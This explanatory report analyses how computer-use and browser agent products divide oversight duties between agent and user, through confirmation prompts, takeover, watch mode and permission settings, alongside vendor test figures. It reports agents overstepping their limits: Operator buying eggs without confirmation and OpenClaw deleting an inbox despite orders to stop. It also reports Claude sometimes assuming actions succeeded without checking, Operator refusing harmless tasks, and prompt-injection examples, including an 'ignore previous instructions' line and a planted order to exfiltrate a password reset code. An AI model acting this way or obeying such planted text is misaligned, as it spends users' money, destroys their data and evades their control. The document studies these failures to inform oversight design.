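# How computer-use and browser agent products assign intervention duties to users

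## What an agent product can ask of its user

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a computer much as a person does, by looking at the screen, moving a pointer and typing. A browser agent does the same inside a web browser. The user describes a task in ordinary language, such as booking a table, reconciling invoices or clearing an inbox, and the agent uses whatever websites or programs the task requires. Companies have released such agents since 2024. An *agent product* is any released service in which an AI model operates a browser, a computer or connected accounts to carry out a user's task.

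These products expect the user to do part of the work of preventing or correcting harmful actions by the agent. Each such task is an *intervention duty*. Some duties are obvious, such as approving a payment before it goes through, but others are easy to overlook, such as reading the web address above a sign-in form. Many begin with a *handback*, a point at which the agent stops and passes a decision or a step to the user. For others, the user has to notice the problem without any signal.

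### How the agent works

OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), the announcement of the model behind the company's browser agent Operator, describes the agent as running in a loop of perception, reasoning and action. The model receives a screenshot, works out the next step from it and the earlier ones, then clicks, scrolls or types. The loop repeats with a new screenshot until the model judges the task complete or needs something from the user.

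Google's developer guide to its Computer Use tool, as it stood in September 2026, describes a model that suggests an action, such as a click at a certain point, and separate software that carries it out. A safety system can label the suggested action as allowed, as needing the user's confirmation, or as blocked. A product can ask its user a question before the software acts.

The October 2026 version of Anthropic's developer guide *Browser use tool* describes a tool that lets the company's model, Claude, read a web page through its accessibility tree as well as through screenshots. The tree is a text outline of the page's links, boxes and buttons. Each element has a reference, such as "ref_2", that the model can use to click it without having to locate it in a picture. The model falls back on screenshots for content that the outline omits, such as graphics that the page draws itself.

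The model can return several actions at once, such as a click, some typing and a press of the Enter key. In its companion guide *Computer use tool*, as it stood on 1 December 2026, Anthropic tells developers to place any human confirmation before each single action, because one batch can complete a multistep action. Anthropic also acknowledges there that Claude sometimes acts as if a step had succeeded without checking the result.

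### Whose browser, and whose sign-ins

A local agent works in a browser on the user's own device, though the model usually runs elsewhere. 9to5Google (2026) reported in January that in Chrome's auto browse feature, a model in the cloud chooses the clicks and the user's machine carries them out. A local browser is attractive because the user is already signed in to sites there. According to the August 2026 version of Google's help page *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the company's agent Gemini Spark can reach every site the user can when it works in the local browser, including signed-in sites. The user must keep the device awake and Chrome running.

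A remote agent uses a browser on a computer in the vendor's cloud. OpenAI's help page *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, as it read in late November 2026, describes a browser with its own cookies and sessions and no access to the user's saved passwords. The agent keeps working after the user closes the computer or turns off the phone, and pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation. Once the user signs in to a site in the cloud browser, the session stays open for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it.

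Some products fall in between. *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork*, an Anthropic product announcement (August 2026 version), describes an agent browser that runs inside the desktop app on the user's machine but stays separate from the user's own browser. Users can copy their sign-ins to it site by site, but the transfer excludes banking, email and single sign-on sites unless they choose to include them. Where the browser runs therefore doesn't determine which accounts it can reach. Its location largely determines whether anyone is likely to be watching, but the damage a wrong action can do depends on the accounts.

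### Three sources of harm

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a safety report released with Operator, groups risks by whether the user, the model or the website is at fault.

A user may ask the agent for something harmful. In OpenAI's example, the agent refuses to order chemicals to a home address. A confirmation prompt does little to prevent this kind of harm, since the person answering it wants the harm. Vendors therefore rely on refusals, blocked websites and account monitoring, and the user's duty is mostly to follow the usage policy.

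OpenAI ran its January 2025 computer-use model without safeguards on 100 prompts resembling everyday tasks and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to undo within a few minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong recipient, a wrongly dated reminder to take medication and the wrong item in a food order. Newer models may well err less often, but the kinds of error are still instructive because a reminder with the wrong date looks normal on the screen.

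The website may be hostile. In a *prompt injection*, someone plants text in a page, an email or a file, and the agent mistakes it for an instruction from its user. The attack is possible because the model receives both the user's request and the page's contents as input and can confuse them. Anthropic's browser guide gives a crude example, a line on a page telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and go to another address. OpenAI's system card gives a subtler one, an email that appears to come from the user and asks the agent to fill in a survey. In that example, the safeguards worked and the agent asked before opening the link.

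Vendors train their models to resist such text and add further checks. When Anthropic's classifiers flag a suspicious passage, they steer Claude to check whether the instruction really came from the user. Anthropic lets developers turn this protection off and gives an agent with no human in the loop as an example of a case it doesn't suit, which suggests that the check often leads Claude to ask a person. The company still advises developers to use an account with few privileges when a task requires signing in, and to require human confirmation for changes to the account.

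OpenAI classifies prompt injection under model mistakes, and the two look alike to the user. Either can cause an unexpected purchase, and the same confirmation prompt can stop it, but an attacker has a reason to make the action look ordinary.

### The forms a duty takes

Seven duties recur in these products, in different combinations.

| Duty | What the user does | When |
|---|---|---|
| Setting rules | Chooses which sites, accounts or actions the agent may use, and how often it must ask | Before the task |
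| Plan approval | Accepts or changes a list of intended steps | Before the first step |
| Confirmation prompt | Answers yes or no to one particular action | Just before that action |
| Takeover | Operates the agent's browser directly, then returns control | When the agent is stuck or reaches a step reserved for the user |
| Watching | Follows the agent's actions as they happen, ready to step in | Throughout the task, or on certain sites |
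| Stopping | Halts the agent without waiting for a question | On noticing that something is wrong |
| Checking the result | Compares the outcome with the request and repairs what it can | Afterwards |

The duties depend on one another. A permissive rule at the start removes later prompts, and a user who misses a prompt must find the error in the result. A user also needs a stop control within reach to stop the agent. The programmer Simon Willison quoted a user of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, who in early 2026 had told it to confirm before acting and then watched it delete an inbox. The user sent several messages from a phone telling it to stop, but the deletions continued, and the user had to run to the computer to end them.

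### One order of shoes

In the Operator system card, OpenAI uses a shoe purchase to explain why some actions need safeguards. Suppose a user asks for running shoes in size 43 for no more than 120 euros.

The user may set rules about which shops the agent can visit before it opens a page. A product with plan approval then lists the agent's intended steps, such as searching three retailers, comparing prices, and ordering the cheapest pair of shoes. This is a good time for the user to correct a misunderstanding, for example by specifying trail shoes, but a plan cannot cover pages the agent has not yet seen.

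The agent rarely hands control back to the user during the search. This is also when it reads the most text written by strangers, and a product review could contain planted instructions to buy from another shop. The user might notice the jump to an unfamiliar address and stop the task, as OpenAI asks users of its cloud browser to do, but only if they are watching.

When a retailer requires a sign-in at checkout, an agent in a remote browser with no open session has to stop. The user then either takes over or fills in a secure form after checking the web address. In a local browser, the user may already be signed in, in which case the agent continues without stopping and the user loses a natural point to review what it has been doing.

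The agent next has to choose a size from a drop-down menu. Anthropic notes in its computer-use guide that these menus can be tricky for Claude to operate with the mouse. An agent that also tends to assume its actions succeeded could leave the menu on 42 and continue as though it had chosen 43.

Confirmation prompts usually appear at payment. In January 2026, Chrome's auto browse went further and required users to press the buy button themselves, according to 9to5Google. The difference matters because the model writes the confirmation question itself in OpenAI's examples from Operator. If it has wrongly recorded a shoe size as 43, it may repeat the error in its question, and a user who reads only the question will approve the wrong shoes. A user who must press the button on the shop's own page at least has the basket in view.

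After the purchase, the user checks the order email for size, address and total, and cancels or returns the shoes if necessary. OpenAI graded actions by how severe the harm could be and how easily the user could reverse it. By that measure, ordering the wrong shoes is a minor mistake. Stock trades can't be returned the way shoes can, and OpenAI barred Operator from making them at all.

### Watching and answering

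The duties differ most in how much attention they demand, and driving automation has an established vocabulary for that difference. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard better known as J3016, sorts driving features into six levels, from 0 to 5. The important boundary for the user's attention is between Levels 2 and 3.

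At Level 2 the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must *supervise* it, which means monitoring it constantly and correcting it without waiting for an alert. At Level 3 the system does all the driving under certain conditions. The person becomes a *fallback-ready user*, who does not have to monitor the road but must respond when the system issues a *request to intervene*. *Levels of Automation*, a summary by the US road-safety agency NHTSA, describes Level 2 as "you drive, you monitor" and Level 3 as being available to take over upon request. SAE International compares the Level 3 user to someone who can respond to a fire alarm or a ringing telephone without having monitored it.

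This section uses the distinction to gauge how much user attention an agent product relies on. Vendors do not certify their agents against J3016, which covers only motor vehicles on the road.

SAE defines a role by what the design expects of a person, so a driver who neglects the road still has the role of driver. Help pages and terms of service likewise assign duties to users whether or not they perform them. SAE's levels also apply to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can require supervision on one stretch of road and only readiness to take over on the next. An agent product's demands can vary too. Operator's *watch mode* paused the agent on sensitive sites such as email whenever the user became inactive or left the page, while on other sites the user mostly had to answer when asked.

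The comparison is limited because a Level 3 car is still moving when it requests help. In SAE's example, it drives on for several seconds, slowing down, while the person takes over. An agent can usually wait, so a late answer tends to cause delay rather than danger. However, a Level 3 user must also respond to obvious failures, such as a burst tyre, and a remote browser gives its user no such physical cue. The user's intervention then depends on the agent detecting that it needs help. An agent that has mistaken planted text for its user's instructions, or recorded the wrong shoe size as the right one, may never alert the user. Unless a separate monitor catches the error, that is left to a person who happens to be watching or who checks the result after the order has gone through.

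## OpenAI's Operator and ChatGPT agent: confirm, take over, keep watching

OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025 as a research preview for US subscribers to its Pro plan. It appears to have been the first consumer browser agent with a full published scheme for when the user had to step in. OpenAI described the scheme in the system card and the launch announcement, *Introducing Operator* (2025). The company has since replaced both the product and the models behind it, so the figures below are historical.

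### How OpenAI graded the risks

OpenAI graded both tasks (the goals a user sets) and actions (the steps the model takes towards them) by severity and reversibility. Buying shoes, sending an email and deleting a calendar event each required a safeguard. OpenAI ruled out a few tasks altogether, such as stock trades.

OpenAI published the principle but not its full grading of actions. The system card refers to 20 categories of risky action without listing them, so users could not check in advance whether the agent would ask before, for example, changing a delivery address.

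Confirmation prompts and refusals followed directly from the grades. Takeover depended instead on what the user had to type, and watch mode depended on which site the agent was using.

### Four ways of involving the user

OpenAI wanted Operator to ask before finalizing any action with an effect outside the browser. The model's system prompt, or standing instructions, was more specific. The security researcher Johann Rehberger obtained a copy in early 2025, and Willison's *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* includes an extract. Under these instructions, the model must ask for confirmation before the last step of a task that submits a purchase, deletes or edits data, makes an appointment, sends a message, manages an account or moves files, but must not ask before intermediate steps such as adding items to a cart.

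This limits interruptions, since the user typically answers once, near the end. But the user then has to check the product, size, address and price at once, after steps they may not have seen. The instructions also rely on the model to recognize the last step.

Takeover covered sign-ins, payment details and CAPTCHAs. OpenAI said that Operator neither collected nor took screenshots of what the user entered in this mode. The main purpose was to keep passwords and card numbers away from the model. Takeover also brought the user to the page briefly, but to fill in a form rather than to check the agent's work. Operator was also supposed to hand back control when it got stuck, and the user could take over unprompted at any time.

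OpenAI used watch mode on particularly sensitive sites, such as email and financial services, because a mistake there could do more damage. An agent working in an inbox might, for instance, accidentally share something private. Watch mode paused the task when the user was inactive or absent, and the user could resume it on returning. It could detect whether the user was present, but not whether they were paying attention. It also didn't prompt the user to check anything, so someone supervising Operator in an inbox had to spot a wrong recipient unaided, unless the agent also stopped for confirmation before sending.

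On other sites, OpenAI presented leaving the agent unattended as normal. In the launch video, according to GoTranscript's transcript *Introducing Operator*, one presenter said of a colleague's restaurant booking that in practice "you wouldn't have had to watch this." In the launch announcement, OpenAI suggested running several tasks at once, such as ordering an enamel mug on Etsy while booking a campsite. That would work on ordinary shopping sites, but two tasks in watch mode would presumably have interfered with each other, since the user would have had to leave one to attend to the other.

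OpenAI trained Operator to decline banking transactions and high-stakes decisions, such as whether to accept a job application. When it declined, the user had to do the whole task. OpenAI deliberately made the first release cautious, which also led it to refuse more harmless requests. On a standard test for these wrongful refusals, Operator passed 55% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-4o, the general-purpose model it was built on.

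A separate monitor also checked the screen for prompt injections and, when it suspected one, paused the agent and returned the task to the user. It missed one of 77 attempted attacks from OpenAI's testing sessions, a borderline case that had not fooled Operator. It also flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300. Real attacks may be rarer than that, in which case most of the warnings users see would be false alarms, and users might learn to dismiss them.

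### What the tests measured

OpenAI reported three main tests of how Operator handled mistakes and high-risk tasks.

The first was the run of 100 everyday prompts without safeguards. Of its 13 errors, five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe: the misdirected email, the misdated medication reminder and the wrong food item already mentioned, and two cases of labels wrongly removed from emails in bulk. The label removals involved no payment or message, but to repair the damage the user has to work out which emails had which labels. Five is a small count, and a second run of the same size could easily have produced two serious errors or ten.

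The second test covered confirmations. OpenAI gave the model, now with its safeguards, 607 tasks across the 20 risky categories and measured how often it asked for confirmation when it should have. The average was 92%, so the agent failed to ask in about one case in twelve. This measure, called *recall*, doesn't penalize unnecessary questions, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100% but be close to unusable. OpenAI did not report in the card how often Operator asked unnecessarily.

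For the third test, OpenAI generated high-risk tasks that Operator was meant to decline, such as banking transactions. The model refused 94% of them.

OpenAI also wrote that confirmations had reduced the risk from model mistakes by about 90%. It did not explain the calculation or describe a second run of the 100 prompts with the safeguards switched on. Unlike recall, which measures whether the agent asks for confirmation, a reduction in risk also depends on what the user does next.

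A simple model shows the gap. Suppose that the agent asks before a share *c* of its harmful errors, and that the user notices the error in a share *d* of those cases. If noticing always leads the user to stop the action, confirmations prevent

*c* × *d*

of the harm. With *c* at 92%, a user who notices every error brings the reduction to 92%. If the user notices half of them, it falls to 46%. A reduction of 90% would require the user to notice about 98% of the errors put in front of them. The closeness of OpenAI's figure to the recall score suggests that the company may have assumed a nearly perfect user, but that is a guess.

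OpenAI reported no test of *d* in the card. It said only that a confirmation gives the user "a chance to intervene" before a mistake takes effect. Only a test with people could show whether they use that chance. The card's two sample confirmations suggest what such a test would have to examine. In one, Operator has selected all the emails under a Gmail label and asks whether to delete them. The question is clear, but, as with the shoe size, the user has to look at the page to catch a wrong selection.

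OpenAI also did not publish a figure for how reliably Operator asked for help when stuck. Futurism, a technology news site, quoted an early user who complained that Operator "didn't ask for help when it clearly needed to."

### The eggs

In February 2025, Washington Post journalist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. Operator needed sign-ins for grocery delivery services to run the search. It then bought a carton without first getting his confirmation, which arrived at his door. The charge was $31.43, according to *Incident 1028* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI.

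OpenAI told The Washington Post that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. The company said it was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations." It promised stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous situations where the agent should ask the user.

The other safeguards probably would not have helped. The sign-in provided for the search was evidently enough for a purchase too, so the agent did not have to stop for payment details. OpenAI had not named grocery sites as an example for watch mode, and it advertised buying food as a use, so the agent had no reason to refuse. That left a single confirmation prompt to prevent the charge. A user who thinks they have asked for a price comparison also has little reason to watch for a purchase.

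The financial harm was small, but OpenAI's 92% figure had implied that the product would fail to ask in some cases. A user who relied on being asked would sometimes discover an action only afterwards, from a receipt or a delivery.

In March 2025 OpenAI began offering the same model to selected developers, who could also use it outside the browser. The model scored 38.1% on OSWorld, a set of test tasks on ordinary computer desktops, and OpenAI recommended human oversight in such settings. Testers looked for sensitive tasks on which the model failed to ask for confirmation. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards helped but that the model could still make mistakes.

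### The o3 version

On 23 May 2025, OpenAI replaced the model inside Operator with one based on o3, a newer model trained for step-by-step reasoning. The four treatments stayed in place. In an addendum to the o3 system card, OpenAI (2025) said it had given the model extra training on when to ask and when to refuse.

On the same confirmation test, the new model scored 94%, up from 92%. It asked before every financial transaction in the test set, the kind of action that had gone wrong in the egg purchase. On a test of agent tasks, it wrongly refused 13% of harmless requests, down from 30%, so it handed fewer legitimate tasks back to the user. Watch mode still applied to high-risk sites such as email.

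Confirmations were also meant to stop the agent from giving away private data. OpenAI credited them with removing most of that risk, and a manual review of nine scenarios found little remaining risk, though nine are too few to estimate how often leaks would occur. This protection again depends on the user noticing that a form contains something they did not mean to share.

### ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent replaced Operator on 17 July 2025. It combined Operator's remote browser with a text-only browser, a terminal for running code, and *connectors*, which let the agent read from services such as Gmail and Google Drive. It was also available to far more people, because OpenAI opened it to Pro, Plus and Team subscribers at launch. OpenAI's release notes, *ChatGPT agent* (2025), record that Enterprise and Edu plans followed on 8 August.

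OpenAI acknowledged in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) that a wider range of tools and users made the agent riskier overall than Operator. It kept the same division of labour: the agent asked before taking actions with real-world consequences, users took over the browser to sign in, users had to actively supervise critical tasks such as sending email, and the agent was meant to refuse bank transfers. Users could also follow an on-screen narration of the agent's work and interrupt or stop the agent at any time.

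OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reported confirmation results in more detail than before. Overall recall was 91.0%, which OpenAI called an underestimate because of flaws in the test. For the most serious actions, the agent asked before 100% of financial transactions, 100% of changes to permissions, such as who can open a shared document, and 99.9% of high-stakes messages. These separate results are more informative for users because the overall figure could hide missed confirmations for payments. They suggest that the misses were mostly on less serious actions.

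| OpenAI's tests | Operator (January 2025) | o3 Operator (May 2025) | ChatGPT agent (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for a needed confirmation, as first published | 92% | 94% | 91.0% |
| Asked for a needed confirmation, as given in July 2025 | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |
| Refused high-stakes financial tasks, as given in July 2025 | 92% | 98% | 89% |

OpenAI's July figures for the two older models are lower than the ones it had published earlier, and it did not explain why. The drop is as large as the differences between the models, so the overall scores do not show that any of the three was clearly better at asking.

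Refusals fell more. ChatGPT agent failed to refuse about one in nine high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, compared with one in fifty for o3 Operator. Because ChatGPT agent almost always asked for confirmation before financial transactions, its prompts may have caught many of the tasks it failed to refuse. If so, some of the work of preventing bad transfers had moved from the model to the user answering the prompt.

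Watch mode became stricter in one way. When the agent used its visual browser in a sensitive setting, such as an email or bank account, watch mode came on for the rest of the run. The agent paused if the user became inactive or left the ChatGPT conversation. A user who signed the agent in to an inbox at the start of a long task therefore had to stay until the end, even if the agent spent most of that time on harmless sites.

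OpenAI described watch mode as covering only the visual browser, though. The agent could summarize an inbox through a connector without using the browser, but it had to sign in through the browser to act on the site. Watch mode therefore protected users more against the agent sending the wrong email than against it reading a malicious one, and reading is how planted instructions reach the model.

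The model's own resistance to those instructions was uneven. In a test of attacks that required it to fetch private information and pass it on, ChatGPT agent resisted 67%, compared with 75% for its predecessor, o3 Operator. It did better on attacks that tried to distract it with irrelevant instructions in the visual browser, resisting 95% compared with 89%. These results exclude the separate monitors and the user, so the remaining attacks were left for those safeguards to catch.

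OpenAI described the supervision requirement as provisional. It said in the system card that it might revisit watch mode, and in the launch announcement that it would continue to adjust how much oversight it required from users. Other features were already designed for users who would leave. The phone app sent a notification when a task was done, and users could schedule a finished task, such as a metrics report, to repeat every Monday morning. A scheduled run that reached a site that required watch mode would presumably have had to wait for the user.

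*ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in the MIT-hosted AI Agent Index catalogue, reports that the agent could also proceed in some cases when it asked for feedback and received none. The entry lists checking out a shopping cart among the steps that did require the user's input.

### The advice to keep monitoring

OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT agent*, placed a broader duty on users than the product enforced. The version from about the start of June 2026 listed confirmations, refusals, monitoring for prompt injection and watch mode, then warned that these safeguards did not eliminate all risks. OpenAI wrote that it remained important "to monitor ChatGPT agent and exercise care when using it," and that users should stop a task immediately if anything seemed suspicious.

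That advice applied everywhere, but watch mode paused the agent only in sensitive settings. Elsewhere the agent kept working whether or not anyone was watching. OpenAI said on the same page that tasks usually took 5 to 30 minutes, so a user who followed the advice literally would have spent that long watching. For a short errand, this could easily take longer than doing the job by hand.

OpenAI gave an example of what the user might have to notice. The agent, which has access to the user's calendar and recent emails, is looking for a restaurant for a group dinner. It comes across a malicious comment with instructions to find a password reset code in Gmail and send it to another website. The warning sign would be the agent opening an unrelated email during the restaurant search. The user might see that in time if they were following the narration, but not if they only came back for the finished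 shortlist.

The rest of OpenAI's advice was more practical because users could follow it before leaving. It told them to connect only the apps a task needed, consider how sensitive a site was before signing in, avoid open-ended requests such as "Check my email and handle everything," and clear the remote browser's data after sensitive sessions. These steps limit what a mistake or an attack can reach, even when nobody is watching.

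OpenAI counted only a user's initial requests toward the monthly allowance, which was 40 messages on the Plus plan in June 2026. Sign-in steps and answers to the agent's questions did not count. After a user took over and then returned control, the agent sometimes had to restart the run or ask the user to step in again.

### Withdrawal in 2026

OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT agent in the summer of 2026, about a year after its launch. By about mid-August, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page opened with a notice that the product was no longer available and directed readers to ChatGPT Work and its cloud browser. Most of the old text remained below the notice, including a description of agent mode as "currently available" on paid plans and instructions for users to monitor it.

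Many users seem to have had no warning before ChatGPT agent disappeared. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record the launch of ChatGPT Work on 9 July 2026 and, on the same day, the planned retirement of Atlas, the company's browser. The notes appear to contain no retirement notice for ChatGPT agent. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*, a subscriber posting as Bradleycooper asked why the feature had vanished without notice. A reply signed "Mark G." treated the disappearance as a fault under investigation and suggested typing "@agent" instead. Other users tried that, reinstalling the app and narrowing the browser window, and some of these workarounds worked for a while.

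Later posters worked out that ChatGPT Work was the replacement, and several missed having the agent hand control back to them. One wrote that Work could open LinkedIn but could not continue once the site required a sign-in, because it had no way to let the user take over. Another had signed in manually, but Work then refused to operate the page. Takeover had made the agent useful to these users, because without it the agent could not work in their accounts.

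On 25 August 2026 OpenAI added sign-in to Work's browser for Plus and Pro subscribers. It kept confirmations for consequential actions such as payments and reservations, but told users they could now hand off a task on a signed-in site and "step away while it keeps working."

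## OpenAI's cloud browser, dots and Wallet: work continues when the user leaves

The cloud browser in ChatGPT Work carries out tasks the user sets. Dots, the always-on agents OpenAI released in September 2026, can also start work without being asked. Unlike watch mode, neither requires the user to stay at the screen. OpenAI instead relies on rules the user sets beforehand, automated checks, and questions to the user at particular points.

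### From public pages to signed-in accounts

The first version of the cloud browser worked only on public pages, according to OpenAI's help page from mid-July 2026, so it required little of the user. The agent could not accept passwords, use autofill, sign in or complete a payment, and the task stopped if a site required any of these. It could look for flights, check whether a nearby store had an item, or ask businesses for quotes through their public contact forms.

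An agent with no website account or payment card can't make a purchase by mistake, but it may still have access to private information. ChatGPT could use information from connected apps while working on websites, for example by taking a parcel's details from the user's email and entering them on a tracking page. An agent that can do this could also pass private information to a stranger, either through its own error or because someone had planted instructions on a page.

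The late November 2026 version of the page also covers signed-in sites and payments. It includes several handbacks that the July product did not need.

| Situation | Mid-July 2026 | Late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reaches a new website | No permission step described | Asks the user first, by default |
| The site requires a sign-in | The task stops | The task pauses and the user fills in a secure form |
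| The task involves a payment | The task stops | The agent asks for confirmation, on sites where it can pay |
| The agent gets stuck | It may stop and return the page for review | It asks the user to take over |

One of OpenAI's examples in the newer version is signing in to a utility account to compare plans. Suppose a user requests this from a phone and also asks ChatGPT to switch to the cheapest plan. ChatGPT first asks for permission to open the utility's website. It pauses again at the sign-in page so the user can enter a password and perhaps a security code. Finally, it asks the user to confirm before it switches plans.

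If the user repeats the task a month later, the website is no longer new, and if the session is still open, the user has to answer only the last of the three questions. This is convenient, but if the agent has misread the tariff table, that answer in the chat is the only check before the user gets a new contract.

### Permission to open a website

A *permission mode* is a setting that fixes how often an agent must ask before acting. The cloud browser has three for website access:

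- *Always ask*: the user reviews every request to open a website.
- *Auto approve*: ChatGPT reviews the address and asks the user only if it seems unsafe.
- *Always allow*: ChatGPT can open any website. OpenAI advises against this setting.

Users can also allow or block individual websites, and these choices override the general setting.

With *Auto approve*, ChatGPT takes over part of the user's job. It acts as an *automated reviewer*, a separate model or check that allows, blocks or escalates an action in place of the user. Because it reviews the site's address, it might catch an imitation of a bank's website. It would probably miss the malicious comment in OpenAI's earlier restaurant example, which could appear on a respectable review site. A user who approved the site by hand would miss it too, because the approval request comes before anyone has read the page.

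Users who allow the agent to access a website must still approve any *consequential action* there, which OpenAI defines as a step that is difficult to undo or that binds the user financially, legally or in some other way. Bookings and payments clearly qualify, but other tasks are harder to classify. For example, OpenAI suggests using the cloud browser to reconcile invoices and update records in accounting software. A wrong entry does not bind anyone and is easy to reverse once noticed, so the agent might reasonably make dozens of changes without asking, and the user would have to find any errors afterwards.

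### Signing in, confirming and taking over

Before the cloud browser shows a sign-in request, a second model checks the request and the destination of the user's information for signs of phishing. The user can then inspect the web address, a preview of the form and the live site. The username and password go directly to the remote browser, and the model doesn't receive them. The user only has to fill in a form, whereas takeover in Operator requires the user to operate the browser.

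The phishing check makes the user's own reading of the address a backup. That should help people who rarely look at addresses, although some may look even less once they know a model has checked. OpenAI's help page gives no figure for how often the check misses a fake form.

Confirmation requests appear in the chat. In July, OpenAI told users to check the website and recipient, the item or reservation details, any price or account change, and the action itself before answering. The November version of this guidance omits that checklist, even though the agent can now spend money. It has a shorter list of things to check during a task, including screenshots and confirmation requests.

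OpenAI writes on its help page that ChatGPT "is designed to request confirmation," which doesn't guarantee that it will. Unlike the system cards for Operator and ChatGPT agent, the page gives no figure for how often ChatGPT fails to ask.

If the agent gets stuck, it asks the user to take over on a phone or computer. The user can also request a link to the cloud browser at any time, which lets them check the actual basket or form before approving it, even when nothing seems wrong. Users who want to follow the pages throughout can use the browser built into ChatGPT's desktop app, which OpenAI presents as the place to inspect and annotate pages during the work.

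In July, OpenAI warned that the final screenshot sometimes appeared blank even though the task had succeeded, and told users to review the linked result before trying again. A user who mistook the blank image for a failure could have sent the same request twice.

### Permissions for connected apps

ChatGPT can work through either the cloud browser or connected apps, such as a mail or calendar account, and it chooses between them. OpenAI recommends using a connected app when one supports the task.

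The two routes have different permissions. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, a help page from late August 2026, describes four options for apps, though not every account or app offers all of them. Under the strictest, *Always ask*, ChatGPT asks before it reads or changes anything. Under *Allow read actions*, it can read freely but must ask before making changes. Under *Allow low-risk actions*, it takes low-risk actions automatically, while riskier ones may require confirmation or be refused. *Allow all actions* removes the additional prompts for every supported action. Users cannot choose this option for their whole account in the standard menu, but it may be available for a single app or connected account.

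OpenAI says that actions such as sending an email, editing or deleting a file, changing who can see something, buying something and sharing sensitive information may need additional review. It does not list the actions it considers low-risk. A user who chooses *Allow low-risk actions* therefore accepts OpenAI's judgment without being able to see in advance which actions it covers. As with Operator's 20 unlisted categories of risky action, the user finds this out mainly from which actions prompt a question.

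Users can also change these permissions while answering a prompt. An approval card names the app and the proposed action, and may let the user deny the action, allow it once, allow low-risk actions from then on, or choose *Always allow*. The last two options approve the current action and set a rule for later ones.

An approval prompt is an awkward place to set a lasting rule, because the user wants the current task to continue and *Always allow* offers fewer interruptions. OpenAI limits the risk by withholding that option for actions that require additional safety review, and a saved approval doesn't override its other protections. Still, someone who taps *Always allow* to add one calendar entry may also authorize many later changes to the same calendar. The rule applies only to that connected account, so a person with separate work and home calendars can keep stricter permissions on one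 of them.

These permissions can also change how often ChatGPT asks about similar actions. Suppose a user has chosen *Always allow* for a calendar app but has never changed the cloud browser's settings. ChatGPT may move an appointment through the app without asking, but it should ask before moving one on a booking website, because the change could affect a reservation. The user did not choose which route ChatGPT would take and did not deliberately set different levels of protection for the two.

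### What a dot may do unasked

OpenAI introduced dots at its developer conference on 29 September 2026 and described them in *Introducing dots* as "always-on agents built to handle everything." Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser and works between conversations. A dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026), published on the technology site Android Authority.

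A cloud browser task begins when the user describes it, but a dot can look for tasks itself. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026), a post on the blog of the software company this+that, quotes OpenAI as saying that a dot "looks for ways to help in the background" when the user isn't working with it. During this stage, which OpenAI calls proactive research, the dot reads the user's connected apps with read-only tools, which cannot send, buy or delete anything.

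OpenAI's launch examples suggest that after that, the dot prepares the work and the user approves it. An early tester's dot detected that he had forgotten to invoice a publication and prepared the invoice, but sent it only after he approved. In a demonstration that Keverenge describes, a dot detected that its user was working through dinner, checked the calendar and suggested two food deliveries with prices. After the user chose one, the dot showed the order details and waited for approval. Some tasks, such as changing a password, must always be done by the user.

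In these cases the dot can read, research and prepare alone, while the user approves the step that affects someone else or costs money. The boundary is less clear in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, which announced on 2 December 2026 that dots were coming to the Plus plan worldwide. It gives five everyday examples and mentions approval in only one, a refund request for a television that has since gone on sale. In another, a dot spots a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helps rearrange the shifts. This presumably involves other people's time, but the example doesn't specify whether the dot contacts them or drafts a new rota for the organizer to send.

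Approving a step that the dot proposed is harder than approving one that the user requested, because the user has no request to check it against. A user who asked for running shoes in size 43 can compare the confirmation with that request. When the dot proposes an invoice, the user has to decide whether an invoice is needed at all, whether the amount is right, and whether the dot missed an email in which the client already settled the matter.

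Read-only research also doesn't remove the risk of prompt injection. An instruction planted in an email couldn't make the read-only tools send anything, but it could influence what the dot later proposes. For example, the dot might respond to a false payment reminder by suggesting the payment and preparing it for approval. The approval step still protects the user if they ask where the suggestion came from.

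The dot can also text the user updates without being prompted. OpenAI announced a test version of this feature for Pro users in the US in its release notes for 28 October 2026. The dot can exchange texts only with its user, which prevents strangers from texting it instructions. Because the updates arrive by text, they may reach the user on a train or in a meeting, where there is little opportunity to check the dot's work.

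### Custom Rules and the separate check

*OpenAI's Dots* (Voorhees, 2026), a review on the Apple news site MacStories, reports that a dot starts with access only to its own virtual computer and asks for permission to use other tools as tasks require them. After a few days of use, Voorhees found that these requests "felt natural" and became comfortable letting the dot do more. This is one reviewer's first impression and doesn't show how carefully people answer after months of such requests. Gradual requests are easier to understand than a long permission form on the first day, but no single request shows the user how much access the dot has accumulated.

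The dot can also work on the user's own Mac if the user grants access. Voorhees complained that the user has to grant it from that Mac, which is inconvenient for someone working remotely. But the requirement also prevents anyone from giving the dot access to a home computer by answering a prompt on another device.

*Custom Rules* let the user set limits beyond these access requests. According to Keverenge, the rules can require approval for specific actions or block them. A freelancer might require approval for every email to a client and prohibit the dot from deleting files. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a help page from early December 2026, says that users choose what the dot can do on its own, review its work, and can pause it at any time.

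*How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026) lists "a separate check before dots act" alongside Custom Rules. Together, these safeguards mean that whether an action goes ahead does not depend only on the dot's own judgment.

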